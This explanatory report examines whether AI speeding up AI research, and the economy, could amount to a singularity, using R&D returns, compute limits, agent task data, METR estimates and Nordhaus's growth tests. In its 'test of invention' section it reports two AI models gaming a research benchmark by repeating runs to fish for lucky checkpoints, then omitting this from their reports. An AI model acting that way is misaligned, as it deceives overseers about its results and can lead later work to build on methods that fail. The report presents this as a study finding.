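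### Estimates of the ratio

When a technology grows at a steady rate while research effort rises, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty. The ratio a/b is then the number of doublings in the technology divided by the number of doublings in effort. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times and research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, so the ratio for chips was about 5.

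Chip research, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, is therefore far above the threshold for an explosion. Denser chips did not produce more chip researchers at anything like the same rate, so chip research did not explode. For the US economy as a whole, the figures from Bloom and colleagues give a ratio of about a third, well below the threshold. Falling research productivity alone can't show whether AI is above or below it.

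Estimates of the ratio for software fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) puts it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish but above 1 for several other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use a central estimate of 1.2 for AI, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate that full automation of AI research would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one.

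The figures for AI companies earlier in this report allow a rough check. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, which is 1.8 doublings. If a company's research staff grows 1.6-fold a year, or 0.68 doublings, then efficiency doubles about 2.7 times for each doubling of staff. But this calculation attributes all the progress to researchers, although the compute they used for experiments grew much faster than their number.

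### What happens when compute is fixed

Research effort includes compute for experiments as well as work. One simple way to combine them is

R = L^h · E^(1 − h)

where L is the work done by people or AI, E is the compute for experiments and h is the weight on work. Suppose the two count equally (h = 0.5) and compute for experiments grows fourfold a year. Research effort then grows by 1.3 doublings a year instead of 0.68, and the ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.35.

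That is still above 1, but only if compute rises in step with software. If compute is fixed, better software increases only L, and the ratio has to be multiplied by h. This gives 0.67, so growth fades. That figure is very rough because past progress is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues give a range of 2-fold to 37-fold a year for algorithmic progress, which puts the ratio between about 0.4 and 1.9.

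A survey at OpenAI gives a rough idea of the weight on compute. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep the best coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If losing 30% of compute hurts as much as losing 40% of staff, then 0.7^(1 − h) = 0.6^h, so h, the weight on work, is 0.41. A fixed supply of compute would then lower Davidson and Houlden's central ratio from 1.2 to 0.5. But the answers were hypothetical, and people who keep their agents can more easily spare colleagues, which probably makes work look less important than it is.

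How much limited compute slows AI research also depends on how well extra work can replace compute. AI researchers with limited compute might design experiments that need less of it, spot mistakes before a run starts and stop failing runs early. More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality. But if a new method has to be tested on the largest models, and those models keep growing, the compute needed for a useful test may not fall.

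In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers' work can replace compute. They found that it largely could when they measured compute in the ordinary way, but not when they measured it by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the best current models. The second result would put a ceiling on what extra AI researchers could achieve. Both results came from the same four companies, so the difference was due to how compute was measured.

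OpenAI's experience suggests that compute is already scarce. In August 2026, security restrictions cut the compute going to experiments with its Astra models by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers moved other work onto the free chips and made up about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had other experiments waiting. Companies keep buying chips, but chips take time to make and install. If compute is the limit, the pace of research can rise above today's and then level off.

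### Agents that do research tasks

In 2026, companies began publishing measurements of AI's share of their research. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise could come from better agents, better choices of task or both. Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

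Even if agents did 46% of all research without taking up any staff time, people would still have to do the other 54%, so the same staff could complete about 1.9 times as much research (1/0.54). If agents did 90%, staff could complete ten times as much, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest for agents. OpenAI's results show that its researchers are getting a lot more help, but a self-sustaining loop would require AI to do nearly all the research.

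OpenAI said in its September report that high-level planning was a minimal part of what agents produced. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and they stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). There is no evidence that this made OpenAI's research go nearly six times as fast.

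Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. That share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and that Claude needed some human involvement in every kind of work measured. A separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings, so a consistent bias in its judgment would affect the whole measure. Such a bias is less likely to explain the rise within six months, provided the ratings were consistent.

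Checking the results could become a bottleneck too. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematics on 6 October, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but to check a claim that one training method is better than another, somebody has to repeat the experiment, which takes compute.

### A test of invention

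Epoch AI tested whether an AI could handle a whole research project, from first idea to final result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of AI chip time and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training. The human benchmark was a recent technique in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or had access to the internet.

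On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods rather than inventing a new one. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models then inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest ones. Their working notes show they knew this would happen. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report barely mentioned the repeated runs, and Sol's left them out. In a self-improving loop, this could be worse than an honest failure, because later research might build on methods that don't work.

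Newer models had probably seen the human method during training, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it. But neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the original paper, so the problem was both a lack of ideas and difficulty carrying out an idea the models already knew.

The test is limited evidence against a loop. Epoch compared the AIs with one successful paper, but most human research projects don't produce anything that good either. A better test would compare the AIs with human researchers given the same problem and budget. The test does show that the models of mid-2026 could not reliably produce an important advance on demand.

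In a second experiment with a similar result, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most other tests miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

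These failures are compatible with OpenAI's 46%, because an agent may complete half of the short tasks in a project and still be unable to choose a good question or recognise a worthwhile result. In the formula, such an agent increases part of the research effort, but people remain the bottleneck for the rest. That may already be changing. OpenAI researchers told the company that people had supplied the ideas they sampled behind GPT-6 Astra, but that its coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the researchers had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

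### Is progress already speeding up?

The most direct evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at an estimated 1.9 times their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

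Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI help accounted for about 80% of it. METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

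Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmarks also consist mainly of well-defined tasks, on which AI improves fastest.

If the estimate is right and AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, this could be the start of a loop with a ratio above 1. It could equally be a one-off gain from adding AI labour to a human workforce, which would happen even if the ratio were 0.5. In both cases, research effort rises quickly as AI takes over more of the work, and progress speeds up. Whether it keeps speeding up becomes clear only once AI does most of the work.

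In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Google's documentation, Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither of Google's two thresholds in this area. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates about a 31% chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027.

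### Superintelligence within a year or so

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that in November some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway feedback loop. That month Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and Christiano told Hinton that AI might become smarter than people within 18 months.

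Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 even without further acceleration. Their argument then requires feedback to extend AI's abilities to the remaining fields within months. That would probably require the ratio to be well above 1, or the one-off gain from full automation to be very large. The automated researchers would also have to find ways to teach AI the kinds of judgment that are hard to score. Tadepalli's objection that faster AI research need not mean rapid mastery of other subjects applies mainly to the spread to other fields.

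Company leaders have gone further and declared that the singularity has begun. Sam Altman said so in July 2026, though he described the change as a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the IMF in October that it had begun that year. The definition used here requires technology to be changing too fast for people to follow or control. METR could still measure Anthropic's progress by interviewing staff and reading its data, so at least that part of AI research had not reached this stage. OpenAI plans to have an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, a slower pace than such statements suggest.

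More cautious forecasters can be wrong too. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to score 33% on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. But it solved only five of 15 problems, and writing difficult programs is only one part of research.

In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether an intelligence explosion had started. Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to show progress accelerating, but a single unusually large increase in training compute could have caused the jump. METR's later study weakens that explanation but doesn't settle how the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research will behave.

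The difference may not become visible for some time. In the earlier example with b = 0.5, a ratio of 1.2 makes growth about 7% faster after each doubling, and a ratio of 0.8 makes it about 7% slower. After four doublings, the two growth rates would differ by a factor of 1.7, which is less than the gap between the ends of METR's confidence interval. Four doublings take a little over two years at the rate of algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. The effect would be detectable sooner if the ratio were much higher or lower, but if it is close to 1, 2027 will arrive before researchers can tell from the measurements whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

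## Whether the economy could grow fast enough for a singularity

Faster AI research would amount to a singularity only if it also transformed life outside the AI companies. Economists look for signs of that change in growth statistics. If machines could do most kinds of work, a country could produce far more each year, and its GDP would rise much faster. GDP is a better test than the price of computing because it weights each product by what people pay for it. A chip can become a thousand times cheaper while food, houses and haircuts cost as much as before.

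### What explosive growth would mean

An economy that grows at a rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Size in 2045 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.5 |
| 4% | 18 years | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 6.1 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 32 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 146 |

Economists call growth far above the historical trend "explosive", though they have no agreed threshold. American growth has stayed near 2% a year for decades. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) report much higher forecasts from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei has suggested 10–15% a year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic an economy that doubles every year. Moll and Imas recommend asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich would require growth of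 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich would require 16.6%.

Growth has jumped before. British income per person rose by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and by 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913, about 15 times as fast. But Clancy (2026) argues in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* that years with ten times the average growth were fairly common before industrialisation and are rare now. Relative to normal year-to-year variation, an equally large acceleration today would raise growth in the richest countries to only about 2.8%. This is a good reason not to forecast growth by multiplying today's 2% by 15, but a weak reason to rule out faster growth, because normal variation doesn't limit what a new technology can do.

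### Nordhaus's model

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, turned the singularity into something economists could test. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) followed several drafts, and the January 2017 draft sets out the model in full. The model's two inputs are labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and information capital (computers and software), which improves quickly.

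The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can use one input in place of the other. If σ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually make almost no difference. If σ is above 1, firms rely more and more on computers and growth speeds up. In the standard version of such a model,

capital's share of income ÷ labour's share ∝ (AK/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

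where K is the amount of capital, A its efficiency and L the amount of labour. Suppose capital receives 40% of income. For its share to reach 80%, the ratio on the left has to rise sixfold, from 2/3 to 4. If σ is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so AK/L has to grow 6⁵-fold, or almost 7,800-fold. At 13% a year, that takes 73 years. If σ is 2, it has to grow only 36-fold, which takes 29 years.

When capital does nearly all the work, the growth rate is roughly

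g = h + s · Y/K

where h is the yearly improvement in machines, s the share of output that people invest, and Y/K the output from each unit of capital. If h is 10%, s is 20% and Y/K is 0.5, the economy grows by 20% a year. Because the machines keep improving, Y/K doubles about every seven years, which raises growth to 30% after seven years and 50% after fourteen. Growth accelerates even though the machines never improve faster than 10% a year. Wages soar too, although workers receive a shrinking share of income.

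Nordhaus counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes that level when capital's share of income passes 80%.

### The tests, then and now

Nordhaus proposed six signs of an approaching singularity and checked them against American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats three of those checks with 2026 data.

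| Sign | Nordhaus's result | 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labour with capital (σ above 1) | Ambiguous | Not repeated |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not repeated |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
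| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Not repeated |

Only two of the six results were positive, and Nordhaus called them weak. Capital's share of income had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. These estimates assume that recent trends continue in a straight line. Capital's share had risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and at that pace the singularity would be two centuries away. If AI made it much easier to replace workers, the share could rise far faster than either trend.

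The Stanford lab adds other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. In June 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a takeoff, three as mild and seven as neutral, and it saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". The two rated strong are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in total capital. Their ratings are less impressive than they sound, because the lab compares each indicator with simulations in which its trend stops in 2010. An indicator can therefore count as strong evidence just by rising at its old pace, as both of these have.

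The clearest change since Nordhaus's paper is in the share of capital made up of computers and other information equipment. That share was falling in his latest data but has since returned to its level of the early 2000s, probably largely because of the data-centre boom. But it measures what companies have bought, so a bubble would raise it just as a real takeoff would. Productivity growth, which would show that the equipment was producing economic gains, has stayed within its usual range.

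The lab dropped its test of the ratio of capital to output because its economists think the ratio could rise or fall. Automation might require a lot of new equipment at first, but each unit of capital would later produce more, as in the example above. The lab also lacks timely estimates of σ. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4–0.5, well below the level a singularity needs, but that estimate describes past machines, which could replace people in only some of their work.

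In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could grow by more than 3.5% a year without causing inflation. Between 2002 and 2024 it grew that fast only in 2004 and 2021, according to FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026). Kurzweil says the growth is missing because GDP leaves out the value of free digital services. He estimates that Facebook was worth $287 billion to American users in 2020, or about 1.4% of that year's GDP. Spread over the 16 years since Facebook began, that would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Free services would have to be worth vastly more for their omission from GDP to hide a singularity.

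### The last tenth of the work

Suppose a law firm spends 100 hours on each case, 90 on research and drafting and 10 in court. If AI does the research and drafting instantly and at no cost, but hearings take as long as before, the firm's lawyers can handle ten times as many cases, provided there are enough clients and courtrooms. A better AI would not help them further, because only the court time remains. As with OpenAI's research agents, automating 90% of the work raises output at most tenfold if the rest cannot go faster.

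The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such slow tasks "weak links". *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers became a tiny cost in most work, and the slower parts of the work then limited productivity.

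A tenfold limit would still leave room for explosive growth. If output rose tenfold in ten years, it would grow by an average of 26% a year before reaching the limit. The limit is also higher if people can use the free work to reduce the slow work. For example, the law firm might prepare its cases so well that more of them settle before a hearing.

Jones and Tonetti simulate how weak links would affect growth in a model where automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060, when no weak links remain in the model. These preliminary results, from March 2026, depend on a rough history of automation that Jones and Tonetti compiled by asking ChatGPT which tasks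 machines had taken over.

### When machines do the rest

The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that machines will eventually do the remaining tasks too. Each task they take over raises the limit, and taking over the last one removes it. In Nordhaus's example, replacing one of an aircraft's two pilots doubles the output per pilot, but replacing the second makes it infinite.

Many of the remaining tasks are physical, so the machines would have to include capable robots, which could also build more robots. Suppose a fully automated group of mines, factories and power stations produces goods worth half its value each year, its owners reinvest 60% of that, and 10% of the equipment wears out annually. The group then grows by 20% a year (0.6 × 50% − 10%). Investment on this scale cannot produce such growth today, because there are too few workers to run the extra machines.

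The Stanford lab tracks this by estimating how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, counting every supplier in the chain. That share would approach 100% if machines could build electronics without people, but it has been flat or falling slightly.

Moll and Imas accept that full automation could in theory produce explosive growth, but they think several things would have to happen together in practice. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy and research. Firms would have to invest and find buyers, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the goods that machines make. AI-driven cyberattacks would also have to stay rare enough not to destroy much of the gain.

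How much automated goods add to growth depends on their share of spending. If they account for half of all spending and their output grows by 50% a year, they add 25 percentage points to growth. If they become so cheap that they account for only a tenth, the same 50% adds 5 points. People may then spend more on land, live performances or care from another person. Nordhaus found a slight shift of this kind in American data from 1929 to 2012, though it reduced growth by only about 0.1 points a year.

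Moll and Imas think growth of 4–5% is more reasonable to expect over the next 10 to 15 years. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win even if growth reached 12%, so the bet is a weaker claim than their forecast.

### What economists and AI workers expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public to forecast American economic growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. This is far below explosive growth, though higher than the usual official and private forecasts of about 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term.

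Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. In this scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. Under these conditions, the experts expected growth of about 4% a year by 2050, and the economists alone expected 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%. AI would cause about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs.

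A forecast of 4% is surprisingly low for a world with such machines. Employers would have had 20 years to adopt them by 2050, so slow adoption can hardly be the only reason. The forecasters must also expect lasting bottlenecks, restrictive laws or limited demand. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would therefore settle only part of the argument over a singularity.

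Economists know that earlier inventions spread slowly and that few changed the growth rate much. But none of those inventions could replace people in nearly all their work, so the past is a weaker guide to this scenario than to the next few years. Economists' forecasts also varied widely around the median, and they varied more when Karger and colleagues asked them to assume rapid AI progress.

### Can institutions keep up?

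In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of that transformation will depend on people and organisations, which change more slowly than AI does. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. They do not treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to find out which trials could safely be faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

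A fixed delay postpones growth without necessarily slowing it. If finding a drug takes five years and testing it takes seven, instant discovery would cut the total from twelve years to seven. It could also produce ten times as many candidates, and if hospitals could test them all at once, patients would get ten times as many new drugs after the seven-year wait. A shortage of doctors, patients or laboratories would be a more serious obstacle, because it would limit how many trials could run at once.

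People who expect explosive growth can also answer that most institutions wouldn't have to change at first, because a small automated part of the economy could grow until it was larger than the rest. If it started at 1% of GDP and grew by 50% a year while everything else grew by 2%, that would take about 12 years.

| Year | Automated share of GDP | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.5% |
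| 5 | 6% | 5% |
| 8 | 18% | 11% |
| 10 | 32% | 18% |
| 12 | 51% | 26% |

New companies might build this part of the economy without waiting for old ones to reorganise, and countries that allowed it would soon outgrow those that didn't. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is similarly optimistic and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% by then, and the article attributes the difference to earlier automation.

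This is a good answer to the claim that the slowest institutions must hold everything back. It is weaker against the argument about spending, because the automated companies need customers to keep buying as output multiplies. They also need land, minerals, electricity and building permits, which existing institutions control. In November's elections, American voters backed moratoriums on data centres while the AI-driven part of the economy was still small.

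### What the data would have to show before 2045

If the economy is to grow by 20% a year in 2045, faster growth should appear in the statistics well before then. In the example above, growth reaches 5% almost six years before it reaches 20%, so it would have to pass 5% by about 2039. A slower takeoff would give more warning. If the automated part grew by 30% a year instead of 50%, growth would take about eleven years to rise from 5% to 20%, so it would have to pass 5% by about 2034.

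A single good quarter would prove little. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to recent American growth and found that an annualised rate of 5% in one quarter was within the normal range, while 10% was far outside it. Even 10% could be a rebound from a recession, so several years of growth above 5%, without a slump beforehand, would be better evidence. Elon Musk's forecast can be checked sooner, because around the start of 2026 he predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, or by about the middle of 2027.

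Capital's share of income would also have to rise faster. If it has kept rising at the pace Nordhaus measured, it is now about 45%. To reach 80% by 2045, it would have to rise by 1.8 percentage points a year, nearly four times as fast as before. Productivity growth would have to speed up at the same time, because a rising capital share alone could just mean that companies had gained more power to hold down wages.

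Real interest rates, which exclude inflation, might give the earliest warning because they could rise years before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher returns, and companies would compete to borrow for profitable machines. In June the Stanford lab found real rates elevated but still within their historical range. Government borrowing can also raise them, so high rates would be convincing evidence only if productivity growth followed.
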